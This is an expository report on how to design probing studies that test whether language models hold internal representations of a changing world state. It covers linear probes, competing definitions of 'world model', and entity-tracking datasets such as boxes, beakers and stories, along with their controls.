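# Design requirements for probing language models for internal representations of world state

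## What can a probe show about a model's picture of the world?

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Many texts, such as recipes, game commentaries and stories, describe a situation that changes as the text goes on. A network that continues such texts well may contain an internal record of the situation at each point. Probing is a classic way to look for that record. Researchers train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict one fact about the situation from the network's internal numbers, and they take the probe's accuracy as evidence of what those numbers encode.

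Asking a language model a question would be easier than probing it, but very different inner workings can produce the same right answer. Kenneth Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table. It seems unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game.

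### From a text to a probe

Take this text as a running example:

> The key is in Box A and the coin is in Box B. Move the key to Box B. Take the coin out of Box B.

The world state is the set of facts that hold in the described situation at a given point in the text. A state variable is one part of the world state that has a set of possible values. For example, the location of the key is a state variable whose values are Box A, Box B and "in no box".

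The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector at each token using the vectors at other tokens. The vector at a given token after a given layer is called a hidden state. In most current models, information flows only from left to right, so the hidden state at the end of a sentence depends only on the text up to that point. A 30-token text in a 40-layer model produces 1,200 hidden states, each with perhaps 5,000 entries, and a probe could take any of them as input.

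Suppose the researchers look at the full stop of each sentence, at layer 20. The probe then predicts the key's location from the model's activations at that point.

| Sentence just read | World state | The probe receives | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is in Box A and the coin is in Box B. | Key in Box A, coin in Box B | Hidden state at the first full stop, layer 20 | Box A |
| Move the key to Box B. | Key and coin in Box B, Box A empty | Hidden state at the second full stop, layer 20 | Box B |
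| Take the coin out of Box B. | Key in Box B, coin in no box, Box A empty | Hidden state at the third full stop, layer 20 | Box B |

The probe does not take the words as input. The text never states that Box A is empty, but this follows from the move, and a separate probe could test whether the model represents it.

To build the probe, the researchers collect many texts of this kind and record the true location of the key in each. They run the language model on every text without changing its weights and save the hidden state at the chosen place. Each saved vector and its correct label form one training example. The simplest common choice is a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the vector's entries. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, wrote it as softmax(*Uh* + *b*), where *h* is the hidden state, *U* is a table of weights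 and *b* is a list of constants. *Uh* + *b* gives one score per label, here three, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts *U* and *b* until the correct labels receive high probability. With three labels and 5,000 entries, the probe has 15,003 adjustable numbers, while the language model has billions. Alain and Bengio compared such probes to thermometers because they take readings at many points in the network without changing it.

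A probe must be tested on texts it was not trained on. A linear probe on vectors of 5,000 entries has so many parameters that it can almost always fit 5,000 training examples perfectly, even with randomly shuffled labels. Only success on held-out texts suggests that the probe has found a regularity in the hidden states.

A real study differs from this sketch mainly in scale. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used texts about seven boxes and 100 possible objects. They trained 100 probes per layer, one for each object. Each probe received the hidden state at the last token before the model had to list a box's contents, and it chose among eight labels: the seven boxes and "not present". A box held at most three objects, so at least 79 of the 100 objects were absent from any given text, and probes that always answered "not present"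 would have scored at least 79 per cent. A score that anyone can reach without the model's computation is called a baseline. Because this baseline was so high, Tang and colleagues also scored the probes on only the objects that the text mentioned. On these, the eight-way probes stayed below 30 per cent, while simpler probes on the same token of the same model, which had to say only whether an object was in the box about to be listed, came close to 90 per cent.

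A probing score always depends on more than the language model. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes the score as a function of the probe, the model, and the data used to train each. He also notes that researchers have taken high scores to show the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these terms.

### Why easy reading matters more than information

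In the box example, showing that the information is present somewhere in the model reveals little, because the text fixes the world state completely and all the information is there before the first layer. Later layers cannot add to it. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, if *Z* is computed from *Y* and *Y* from *X*, then *Z* carries no more information about *X* than *Y* does.

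A network's layers can change the form of the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of the raw computer code for the same picture. The code holds at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person in danger. In their measurements on ResNet-50, an image classifier, a linear probe misclassified 99 per cent of images when it was applied to the raw pixels, and 31 per cent when it was applied after the last block of layers. If anything, the network had lost information by that point, but it had made what remained far easier for a linear probe to use.

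The same reasoning explains the preference for weak probes. In his lecture *Language Models as World Models* (2024), Jacob Andreas warns that a deep network used as a probe might learn to parse the documents and work out the world state. Its success would then be evidence about the probe rather than the model. If a linear map suffices, the model's hidden states must already contain the world state in a form that needs little further processing.

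### A definition with two simple maps

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg base a definition of "world model" on this practice. They treat the network as a function from an input space *X* to an output space *Y*, and split it at the place of interest into a first part *f*₁ and a second part *f*₂, with an internal space *Z* between them. The table gives their symbols for the box example and for an example of their own, a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron in that network was found to track the reviewer's mood.

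| Symbol | Role | Box example | Review example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | World | The boxes, the key and the coin | Reviewers and their emotions |
| α | Observation function, from *W* to *X* | Describing the boxes in words | Writing and collecting reviews |
| *X* | Input | The text | The review |
| *Z* | Internal space | Hidden states at layer 20 | Activations of neurons |
| *Y* | Output | Next token | Next character |
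| *M* | Model of the world | Location of the key | Sentiment of the writer |
| φ₁ | Simple description, from *W* to *M* | Looking where the key is | A person's label for the sentiment |
| *g* | Simple readout, from *Z* to *M* | The linear probe | Reading off one neuron |

The space *Z* contains the world model *M* if, for every state *w* of the world,

φ₁(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))).

The equation requires two ways of getting from the world to the model *M* to give the same result. The first is to look into the boxes and record where the key is. The second is to describe the boxes in words, run the words through the first 20 layers and apply the probe. *M* is formally a vector space, so the record might be (1, 0, 0) for Box A and (0, 1, 0) for Box B. Real networks make errors, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept a good approximation instead of strict equality, but they don't specify how good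 it must be.

The definition is empty unless *g* and φ₁ are each restricted. If *g* can be any function and φ₁ is defined as the result of the right-hand side, the equation holds for every network, trained or not. If *g* can be arbitrarily complicated, the hidden states can merely copy the words while *g* tracks the keys and coins. Success would then show that the text contained enough information and that the network had not destroyed it, which is mostly a fact about the text. If φ₁ can be arbitrarily complicated, even the simplest *g* will succeed. One can read out the 17th entry of the hidden state and declare that it models "whatever feature of the world makes the 17th entry large". So φ₁ has to be a description that a person could give and check, such as where the key is. This restriction is vaguer than the one on *g*. It causes no trouble for an artificial world of boxes, but for concepts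 such as whether a remark is toxic, the only practical test may be to ask human labellers.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, reach a similar definition from statistics. They say a network learns the world model if its representation recovers the hidden variables that generated the data, up to a transformation from some simple class, such as a linear one. They, too, need the restriction because of a known impossibility result. When the data-generating process is flexible enough, many different sets of hidden variables fit the data equally well, so the data alone cannot identify the true set.

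### Holding a state and advancing it

The definition requires only that the network represent the current state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave out the ability to simulate the effects of an action, which is what many other authors mean by a world model. In *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), a world model takes a state and an action and produces the next state. In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) require a world model to estimate the present state, including what the input does not show directly, and to keep the information needed to predict future states. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, finds no consensus on the term. It describes one usage centred on understanding the present situation and another centred on predicting how that situation will change, and argues that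 for physical systems understanding should come first.

Andreas treats world models as a matter of degree. A printed map of the solar system shows distances and sizes. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, can also be used to predict the next eclipse, and a full physical simulation can show how the solar system would behave if Mars had never existed. A probe that finds the key in Box B has found the equivalent of an entry on the map. It has not tested whether the network could work out where the key would be if somebody carried Box B upstairs. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) points out that a network's state can contain a variable and the network can still update it incorrectly. In this report, "world model" means an internal representation of the world state, except where the stronger sense is noted.

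### Decoded, computed, used

Even in the weaker sense, a study may make any of three claims about the key's location: that researchers can decode it from the hidden states, that the model computed it, or that the model uses it.

A probe directly measures whether information can be decoded from a model's internal representations. If a linear probe beats the baselines on held-out texts, the information can be decoded. A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing, though researchers have often read it that way. Vakalis calls such a result a "decode null", meaning that one particular probe setup failed. Another kind of probe, or the same probe at another token, might succeed.

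Saying that the model computed the state means that the network itself derived the facts from the words. A probe's success could instead be due to the probe or the text. Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* explains how the probe could be responsible, using a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Even if the network's activations were only a compressed list of the moves so far, a powerful enough probe could learn to reconstruct the board from them.

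In the running example, the rule "output the box named most recently in the same clause as the key" gives Box A, Box B and Box B, which is correct every time. A probe could therefore succeed on hidden states that recorded only this association of words rather than the state of the world. Andreas concedes that something close to this is probably true of his and his colleagues' early results, in which the representation of an object seems to keep the latest text about it and what that text implies. He adds that none of the purely syntactic rules they tried matched the probe's accuracy.

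Vakalis shows in a controlled setting that decoding a variable reveals little about where it came from. She trained small networks on image sequences in which a variable was available both from single frames and, less easily, from change over time. Either source alone was enough for the network's state to encode the variable. She could not determine which source was responsible by probing the finished state, and had to remove one stream of information at a time to find out.

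Whether a model uses the information a probe finds depends on the rest of the network, which the probe does not test. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of probing, because the probe and the model are trained separately and nothing in the procedure connects the probe's output to the model's predictions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe an extreme case in which the hidden state has two parts. One part contains a perfect world model, but the later layers use only the other. Every probe for the world state would succeed, even though the world model would have no effect on the model's output.

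Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by editing the model's hidden states during a run and checking whether the output changes to match. This kind of edit is called an intervention. Radford and colleagues did this with the sentiment neuron. The network wrote negative reviews when they fixed the neuron at zero and positive reviews when they fixed it at one. The neuron did not determine which character came next, so it explained only one aspect of the output. In the story about the key, researchers would change the encoded location from Box B to Box A and check whether the model then continues the story with the key in Box A.

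A model can use information that it did not compute. After the first sentence of the example, it can copy "Box A" from the text and use it effectively without having tracked any change.

### Why the question became one of design

Two studies of similar tasks drew attention to these distinctions. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, reported that linear probes could read the changing states of beakers and of objects in text adventures from the language models BART and T5. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalysed the beaker results, traced most of the success to cases that required no tracking, and built a new task about objects in boxes. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 failed on that task. Of the models they tested without further training on it, only one model, from the GPT-3.5 series, consistently beat a baseline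 of random guesses among plausible objects.

The two results do not strictly contradict each other. The 2021 study read hidden states, whereas Kim and Schuster had the models complete sentences such as "Box 1 contains", and a network may encode a fact that its output does not express. Li, Cao and Cheung offer another explanation, which is that tasks differ in how much of the world state they require and earlier studies had not controlled for this. The wording of the task also matters. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) replaced the numbered boxes with naturalistic stories and found that language models, including some with under a billion parameters, did far better than earlier work had reported. Earlier results had suggested that models needed at least 7 to 13 billion parameters and heavy training on computer code. Because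 results vary this much with the set-up, a score means little without knowing how the study was designed.

To support a conclusion about a world model, a probing study has to meet several requirements. Its texts should be in natural language, and no single word or phrase should reveal the state. The researchers should control how the described world changes, so that they know the true state after every sentence and it often differs from the initial one. The labels should describe the state in terms that the network could plausibly encode, because a probe trained on poorly chosen labels can miss a state that is present. Controls should test whether the probe's accuracy comes from the model's representations rather than from the probe's own training or regularities in the data. The task should distinguish a record of the full world state from a partial record that is only enough for the task,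 such as a count of the objects in each box. The researchers should probe the tokens and layers where the state might be encoded. They should also change the encoded state and show that the output changes to match.

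## What kind of text should the model read?

Much of the best-known evidence for world models in neural networks comes from networks that don't process ordinary language. Researchers train a network on lists of moves from a game, usually with one token per move, and probe it for the position on the board. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) lists studies of this kind on Othello, chess, checkers and mazes. Other papers use the results as evidence about language models in general. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) cites a board-game network to support the view that language models represent the outside world, and *From Tokens to States* (2026) calls the Othello result the "cleanest demonstration" of it. Kim and Schuster dispute this inference, arguing that the chess and Othello results leave open whether language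 models track changes that ordinary sentences describe.

### Game moves and ordinary language

Move lists have several advantages for a probing study. Researchers can generate as many games as they like, and a short program can work out the exact board after every move. Each token has one fixed meaning. The network also starts with no knowledge of the game. As Melanie Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the Othello network trained on 20 million games, and nobody gave it the rules or any indication that a board existed. If the network represents the board, it must have learned to do so from the moves. An ordinary language model's training data includes rule books, strategy guides and published games, any of which could help it guess a position.

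Such studies therefore show that a network can learn to maintain a state when its training rewards it for doing so. Karolina Drożdż and Micha Heilbron make a similar point in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* about transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Other researchers had trained transformers to compute the result of a series of reorderings. That work established that transformers can contain the machinery for tracking, but not that training on ordinary text produces this machinery or that models use it to process a story.

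One of several reasons to expect a difference is that tracking the state of the world helps prediction more in Othello than in ordinary text. A legal move in Othello has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs, so the possible next tokens depend on the arrangement of the board throughout the game. In ordinary text, the next word rarely depends on where a particular object is. A model could predict most of the words in a novel reasonably well while losing track of every object in it.

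Unlike a move list, ordinary language also must be interpreted before there is any state to update. Kim and Schuster give the example of a recipe in which eggs, sugar, flour and baking powder go into a bowl to form "a light batter", and the next sentence mentions "the final batter". To follow the recipe, a reader has to notice that the bowl is a new object, understand that both phrases refer to the same batter, and remember that the eggs are now in it.

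Finally, an Othello board has the same 64 squares in every game, so a network can learn a fixed way of encoding each square during training. But a story can introduce a key, a box and an aunt that the model has never encountered together, so the model has to create a representation of each one as it processes the text.

Templated English, which a program produces by filling in fixed sentence patterns, falls between move lists and natural narrative. The table shows the same two events in each form, starting with the key in Box A and the coin in Box B.

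| | Move list | Templated English | Natural narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two events | K A B; C B 0 | Move the key from Box A to Box B. Remove the coin from Box B. | Mara dropped the key in with the coin, hesitated, and pocketed the coin. |
| Source of the true state | A program computes it | The program that writes the sentences also computes it | A person reads the story and labels it, or writes the story around a known state |
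| Useful prior knowledge | None, if the network trained only on moves | English, and what people usually do with keys and boxes | The same, and how stories usually go |
| Main danger | The result may not carry over to language | Fixed wording may give the answer away | A plausible guess may pass for tracking |

Templated English has been the usual compromise for language models. Kim and Schuster chose it for their task about objects in boxes, and Tang and colleagues still used that task for their probes in 2026. Li, Cao and Cheung also used text for RePlace, the planning task in which they probed language models for different levels of detail.

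### The box dataset

Kim and Schuster's texts, like those that Tang and colleagues probed, describe seven boxes, each holding up to three of 100 possible objects. All the objects could plausibly fit in a box, and a box initially holds two on average. A program picks a random initial state and then 12 random operations, each of which must be possible at that point. An operation puts objects into a box, removes them from a box or moves them from one box to another. Templates turn the initial state and the operations into English.

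The model must state the contents of every box after the initial description and again after each operation. With seven boxes and 13 such points, each scenario yields 91 questions. Kim and Schuster generated 2,200 scenarios.

The texts about boxes also require no unrelated skills, such as arithmetic or chemistry. In the older texts about beakers, the model had to add up units of liquid and know that red and green liquid make brown when mixed. A model could fail at either without having lost track of what the beakers held.

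Even with text this simple, a model can rely on what it has already learned from language. After Kim and Schuster fine-tuned the pretrained language model T5 on about 90,000 box questions, it answered new ones almost perfectly. A copy of T5 trained on the same questions from random initial weights almost always answered that the box was empty. This shows that a pretrained model and one trained from scratch can behave very differently after training on the same data, although 90,000 questions may be too few for training from scratch, since the Othello network had 20 million games to learn from.

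### Kim and Schuster's four requirements

A model that tracks entities should do so whether the text is about beakers or recipes, and whatever the sentence structure. Kim and Schuster point out that this makes tracking hard to test, because the test has to keep the model from guessing the state from the words themselves. They give four requirements for preventing this. They wrote them for tests in which a model answers questions, sometimes after further training or a few worked examples, but the requirements also apply to probing, because a probe learns from examples too.

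First, the states in the test should not follow patterns that are common in the language model's training data. For example, eggs often end up in a bowl, so if a probe reads "bowl" from the hidden state at the word "eggs", the model may have followed the recipe or may just associate eggs with bowls. In the box dataset, the contents are random and the boxes are named only by number, so objects such as a brain or a book have no prior association with a particular box.

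Second, no single word or phrase should predict the state without the preceding text. The beaker texts broke this rule, because after "Drain the fourth beaker" the fourth beaker is empty, whatever it contained before. A probe could succeed by detecting "drain" next to the beaker's name. Kim and Schuster therefore left out any operation that always empties a box. "Remove the bill from Box 4" leaves Box 4 empty only if the bill was alone in it, and the model has to get that information from earlier sentences.

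Some facts are still easy to read from a single sentence. "Move the key to Box B" is enough to locate the key, but not to determine what else Box B contains. Kim and Schuster built two harder versions of the dataset that depend more on context. MoveContents adds operations such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", which do not name the objects. AmbiRef includes similar objects with different adjectives, such as a red guitar in Box 0 and a blue guitar in Box 2. The text omits the adjective when the box makes clear which object is meant, so a reader must know what is in Box 2 to tell that "Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6" refers to the blue guitar.

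MoveContents is especially useful for probing an object's location. If the key is in Box 2, moving the contents of Box 2 to Box 6 changes the key's location without mentioning the key. A hidden state that only associates "key" with the box last named beside it would then give the wrong answer. Kim and Schuster's results suggest that such operations test something extra. When they trained T5 on these versions, it scored slightly below its near-perfect result, and almost all of its mistakes involved the context-dependent operations.

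The third requirement is that the training examples should share few words with the test examples, so that success does not depend on particular phrases. Kim and Schuster find a related problem in the text-adventure experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas. In all of that experiment's games, the chest of drawers was in the bedroom, so a probe could learn this fact from its training examples. More generally, always giving the most common training answer, regardless of the description or the player's actions, was right 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 96.9 per cent for the probe.

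Kim and Schuster created a version of the box task, called AltForms, with two sets of wording. One set has sentences such as "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3". The other has sentences such as "Pick up the furby in Container A and place it into Container C". The two sets share only the words "the" and "into". When T5 was trained on one set and tested on the other, its near-perfect accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above the random baseline. When the training examples also had no more than two operations, its accuracy no longer beat the baseline. This dependence on wording would not have shown up in a study with a single set of sentence patterns.

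The last requirement is that a system should not be able to solve the task by filling slots in a familiar pattern. Suppose a training text reads "The key is in Box 0 and the coin is in Box 1. Move the key to Box 1", and a test text has the same sentences with a cup and a spoon. A system that recognises the pattern can copy the old answer and swap in the new names. To prevent this, Kim and Schuster gave each initial state a signature listing the number of objects in each box. If the seven boxes hold one, one, one, three, one, two and two objects, the signature is 1113122. They made sure that no initial description in the test data matched one in the training data when object names were ignored. Since each box can hold zero to three objects, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible signatures, enough for both sets. Researchers can divide the texts for a probing study in the same way before training the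 probe.

### Text that reports the state

The most direct way to break the rule against revealing phrases is to report the new state after each action:

> Move the key to Box B. The key is now in Box B.

Such reports occur naturally in text games and robot logs, where the environment returns an updated description after every step. They make a probing test trivial, because the hidden state at the end of the second sentence can contain a copy of "Box B" from a few words earlier. The probe would then succeed even if the model had not tracked the move. The true states should be kept in a separate label file that the model never receives.

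*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested Llama 7B, a language model released in 2023, on the box task. The model was right 97.9 per cent of the time for boxes that no operation had touched, whose contents were given in the initial description, but 4.3 per cent of the time for boxes that at least one operation had affected. If the texts had listed the contents of every box after each operation, they would have stated every answer, and the model might have appeared to track the boxes almost perfectly.

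### Is templated text too artificial?

The more researchers control a text, the less it resembles anything people write. Drożdż and Heilbron argue that working through the box texts is closer to solving a puzzle or running a program than to understanding language. If so, a model that can follow a story might still fail because of the format. Kim and Schuster concede that most people could not keep seven boxes in mind, but reply that a transformer has access to every word of the text, so a fair comparison would let people reread it.

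Drożdż and Heilbron tested the objection with short stories about a person tidying a room. Their program fills in names, objects and places, as in the box dataset, but the sentences read like a simple narrative. A character might put a postcard in a drawer, notice a letter there, move both and stop to check her phone. The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places. In one version, people and models had to name an object's final location. In the other, people chose between two continuations, only one of which took the object from the right place. For the language models, Drożdż and Heilbron checked which continuation had the higher probability.

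Forty-eight people had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. Excluding participants who scored below 50 per cent on a task, average accuracy was 75.3 per cent for naming the location and 79.3 per cent for choosing a continuation. People did worse on more complex stories. Their accuracy at naming the location fell from 87.2 per cent at the simplest level to 65.0 per cent at the fourth, the hardest they attempted.

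The models included Pythia, a family of openly available language models of different sizes. On the choice between continuations, where guessing would score 50 per cent, the 70-million-parameter version scored 53.5 per cent and the 12-billion-parameter version scored 89.6 per cent. The 410-million-parameter version already matched human accuracy. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, stayed close to a perfect score at every level of complexity.

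The stories also met the requirement that the states not be guessable from general knowledge. Drożdż and Heilbron replaced ordinary objects with invented words such as "pothlard" and "gallel", and with absurd substitutes such as a volcano or happiness. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the score on ordinary objects.

The study is also evidence against the earlier view that tracking depends on heavy training on code. Code clearly helps on the box task. Kim and colleagues compared models with copies that had extra training on code, and the copies did better, especially when the models were larger or there was more code. But Pythia is not a specialised code model, and it trained on 300 billion tokens of mostly natural language. The need for heavy code training may therefore come from the program-like format of the box texts. Whether a model could learn to track entities without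 any code remains open, because the training data for both Pythia and OLMo 2, the other open model family in the study, included some.

However, the stories have their own weakness. In every example that Drożdż and Heilbron give, the text names the object's final container when the character puts it there, so a model can answer correctly by finding the object's last move and picking out the destination. At the simplest level, a preference for repeating words may be enough. In one story, the only container mentioned is a bag. The correct continuation takes the photo out of the bag, while the incorrect one takes it out of a drawer not mentioned before.

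In the box task, the question is what a container holds, and answering it often requires the model to combine several sentences. In the stories, the question is where an object is, and the text names the object whenever a character moves it. The results show that small models can connect objects with their latest named places in flowing prose, but they are weaker evidence that these models can work out a location that the text leaves unstated. A sentence such as "She tipped the contents of the basket into the drawer" would add the MoveContents test to a natural story.

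Drożdż and Heilbron gave people time limits, which suited their aim of measuring ordinary reading, but a model can consult every earlier word when it answers. Their finding that large models outperform people therefore applies to people reading quickly, not to people who can check the text.

### Changing one word at a time

Another way to separate the state from the wording is to make a very small change to a text that alters what is true. Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGWORLD*, did this with conversations between two people. They began with 77 conversations from existing datasets and made seven kinds of change by hand:

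- negating a statement, so that "he didn't" becomes "he did"
- substituting one object for another
- changing a quantity, for example from two strawberries to three
- swapping two objects, such as the oranges and the watermelons
- changing "all" to "some"
- changing "and" to "or"
- adding a detail that conflicts with common sense, such as a birthday cake that changes colour whenever someone claps.

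This produced 500 conversations with yes-or-no questions, and a partly automatic process produced another 2,114. Some changes to the conversations reversed the correct answer, and others left it the same. Vashistha and colleagues counted a model as robustly accurate on a conversation only if it answered correctly for the original and every altered version.

Two models shared the best robust accuracy on the handmade set, 49.0 per cent. One of them, Phi-3.5-mini, correctly answered 78.6 per cent of questions about the original conversations and 74.1 per cent of those about the altered ones. Its robust accuracy is lower partly because a single mistake fails the whole group. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are little guide to current systems, but they still illustrate how an average can hide answers that do not change when the situation does. In an extreme case, the small model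 Llama-3.2-1B answered "no" to nearly everything, so it was right on 96.0 per cent of questions whose answer was "no" and on 10.8 per cent of those whose answer was "yes".

Vashistha and colleagues asked the models questions rather than training probes, but their pairs of texts would suit a probing study. Changing "he didn't" to "he did" keeps almost all the words and their associations the same, but may change the location of the oranges. If the location changes, a probe that reads it should change its output. A probe that gives the same output for both texts is probably responding to the topic of the conversation.

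Natural conversation also makes the true state harder to establish. Changing "All grapefruits are in the playroom" to "Some grapefruits are in the playroom" matters only because listeners usually take "some" to mean "not all". Logically, the first sentence implies the second if there are any grapefruits. Because the label depends on this convention, a model that interprets "some" literally will be marked wrong.

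### Training on templates and testing on stories

Researchers can use controlled text in one part of a study and more natural text in another. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, trained their probes on templated English and tested them on much less regular text. Each text gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. A program chose these facts at random and put them into simple sentences, such as "Carol lives in Italy." GPT-3.5-turbo then rewrote the templated texts as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish. The researchers knew the true facts in all three versions because the program had chosen them before any text was written.

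Feng and colleagues' method, propositional probes, reads whole statements from the hidden states of Tulu-2-13b, a version of the language model Llama 2. It has two stages. First, four linear probes check each token for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each can also report that it found nothing. This produces a list of words but doesn't show who lives where. The second stage uses an earlier finding that language models mark related words with matching components in their hidden states. To find the part of the hidden state that carries these marks, Feng and colleagues blurred the marks of two people until the model matched them to their countries no better than chance, then measured which small changes to the hidden states restored the correct answers. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the marks. The probe assigns each country, occupation and food to the name whose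 mark matches it best.

Feng and colleagues compared the probes with the simpler method of asking the model about each fact. The table shows the share of texts for which each method recovered exactly the right six facts, and the average overlap between the recovered and true facts. The overlap, or Jaccard index, is the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either. If a probe gets five facts right and one wrong, the overlap is 5/7, or about 0.71.

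| Text | Probes: all six right | Probes: overlap | Questions: all six right | Questions: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templated English | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish translation | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |

The probes also worked on stories and in Spanish, but with many more errors. Random guessing would score close to zero on either measure, so even the Spanish results are well above chance. A study that tested only on templates would have reported 97 per cent and made the probes look almost flawless. Some of the extra errors came from the first stage. The food probe by itself found the right pair of foods in every templated text but in only 58 per cent of the Spanish ones. The matching stage was also essential. When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 dimensions with a random set, the share of perfect results fell to zero even on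 templated English.

They also tested whether the probes merely repeated what the model would answer. They put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before each text and asked the same questions again. The share of templated texts with six correct answers fell from 100 to 7 per cent, but the probes still recovered all six facts from the model's hidden states in 98 per cent of cases.

The method has so far worked only on texts that describe a very small world. In a text about three people, the matching scores did not clearly separate the second person from the third, and further analysis showed that the scores partly reflected the order in which the words appeared. The facts in these texts also never change, so nobody moves to another country or takes a new job. Feng and colleagues leave changes of state to future work.

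## How must the described world change, and how is its true state tracked?

If nothing changes in the texts, as in those used by Feng and colleagues, a probe can show that a model retains information from the text, but not that it would drop facts that are no longer true. Testing whether it would requires a text in which events make earlier facts false, and a reliable record of which facts are true after each sentence.

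### Why a fixed fact cannot test updating

Some facts, such as the latitude of Paris, are the same in every text, so a model can learn them during training and retrieve them whenever the name appears. The geographic positions and dates that Gurnee and Tegmark found encoded in a linear form in the language model Llama 2 are facts of this kind, though *From Tokens to States* cites the finding as evidence that language models contain world models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly contrasts the link between Michael Jordan and basketball, which training fixes, with the Othello network's record of the board, which the network must update as it reads.

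Other facts are specific to one text but don't change within it. If a text puts an apple in Box 1 and later asks what Box 1 contains, the model only has to connect the two mentions of the box. Tang and colleagues call this ability binding and treat it as a prerequisite for tracking. A model that can bind but not track might connect the key with Box A and ignore every later instruction. It would give the same correct location as a model that tracks the key, until the text said "Move the key to Box B."

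### What the simulator has to supply

Researchers usually get the true states from a simulator, a program that stores the described world as data and applies each event to it. This takes four things:

- an initial situation that the text states, so that a reader could work out what follows from it
- a fixed set of operations, each with the conditions under which it is possible and the facts it changes
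- a rule for everything that an operation does not mention, including objects that it affects indirectly
- a label for every fact after every sentence: true, false, or unknown if the text does not settle it.

Suppose the text about the key also puts both boxes in the kitchen, and somebody then carries Box B to the attic.

| Sentence just read | The key is in Box B | The key is in the attic | Box A is empty | The attic is empty |
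|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key is in Box A and the coin is in Box B. Both boxes are in the kitchen. | False | False | False | Unknown |
| Move the key to Box B. | True | False | True | Unknown |
| Carry Box B to the attic. | True | True | True | False |

The last sentence does not mention the key, but it changes which room the key is in. It also settles a question about the attic that the text had left open.

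TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures, does this bookkeeping with logical rules. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), in *TextWorld*, define a game state as the collection of facts that are currently true. Their rule for taking food out of a container amounts to this:

player in room *R*, container *C* in room *R*, *C* open, food *F* in *C* → *F* in the player's inventory

The program can apply the rule only when all four facts on the left hold. It then deletes the fact that the food is in the container and adds the fact that the player has it. The other three facts carry over into the next state, as do all facts that the rule doesn't mention.

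Many text games also store their objects as a tree, as *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (2021) explains. In the tree, the key is under Box B, and Box B is under the kitchen. When the program moves Box B to the attic, the key moves with it, without a special rule for keys.

Each operation should also have only one possible outcome. If a text said only that somebody shook an open box with a coin in it, no program could tell whether the coin had fallen out. In RePlace, the planning task of Li, Cao and Cheung, an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. A simulator can also contain mistakes, so it should be checked too. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) compared a simulator's answers with 11,000 published answers about short synthetic stories, and all of them matched.

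The label "unknown" is the hardest to get from a simulator, because the simulator has a complete record of the world and the reader does not. For example, a player who starts in the bedroom cannot tell that the refrigerator is in the kitchen, although TextWorld has stored that fact from the beginning. The label therefore has to come from what the text implies.

Li, Nye and Andreas express this with a tool from dynamic semantics, the branch of linguistics that studies how each new sentence changes what a listener knows. A situation specifies all the properties and relations of every object. An information state is the set of all situations that fit the text so far. A statement is true in the information state if it holds in all of these situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in only some. Before anybody carries Box B upstairs, the information state includes situations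 with an empty attic and situations with a full one.

### The 2021 study of beakers and text adventures

Li, Nye and Andreas probed for information states in two worlds. The first, Alchemy, consists of seven beakers of coloured liquid. Long, Pasupat and Liang (2016) created it in *Simpler Context-Dependent Logical Forms via Model Projections* to train programs that turn instructions into actions. They generated each example with a program that picked a random starting state and then a series of possible actions, each of which poured, drained or mixed something. They showed the resulting states to people online, who described each change in their own words, with phrases such as "throw the rest out". People therefore wrote the instructions, but the program had already fixed the true states.

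Li, Nye and Andreas placed a description of the beakers' initial contents before each set of instructions, always in the same form ("the first beaker has 2 green", and so on). This made every later state computable from the text, so every statement about a beaker was known to be true or false.

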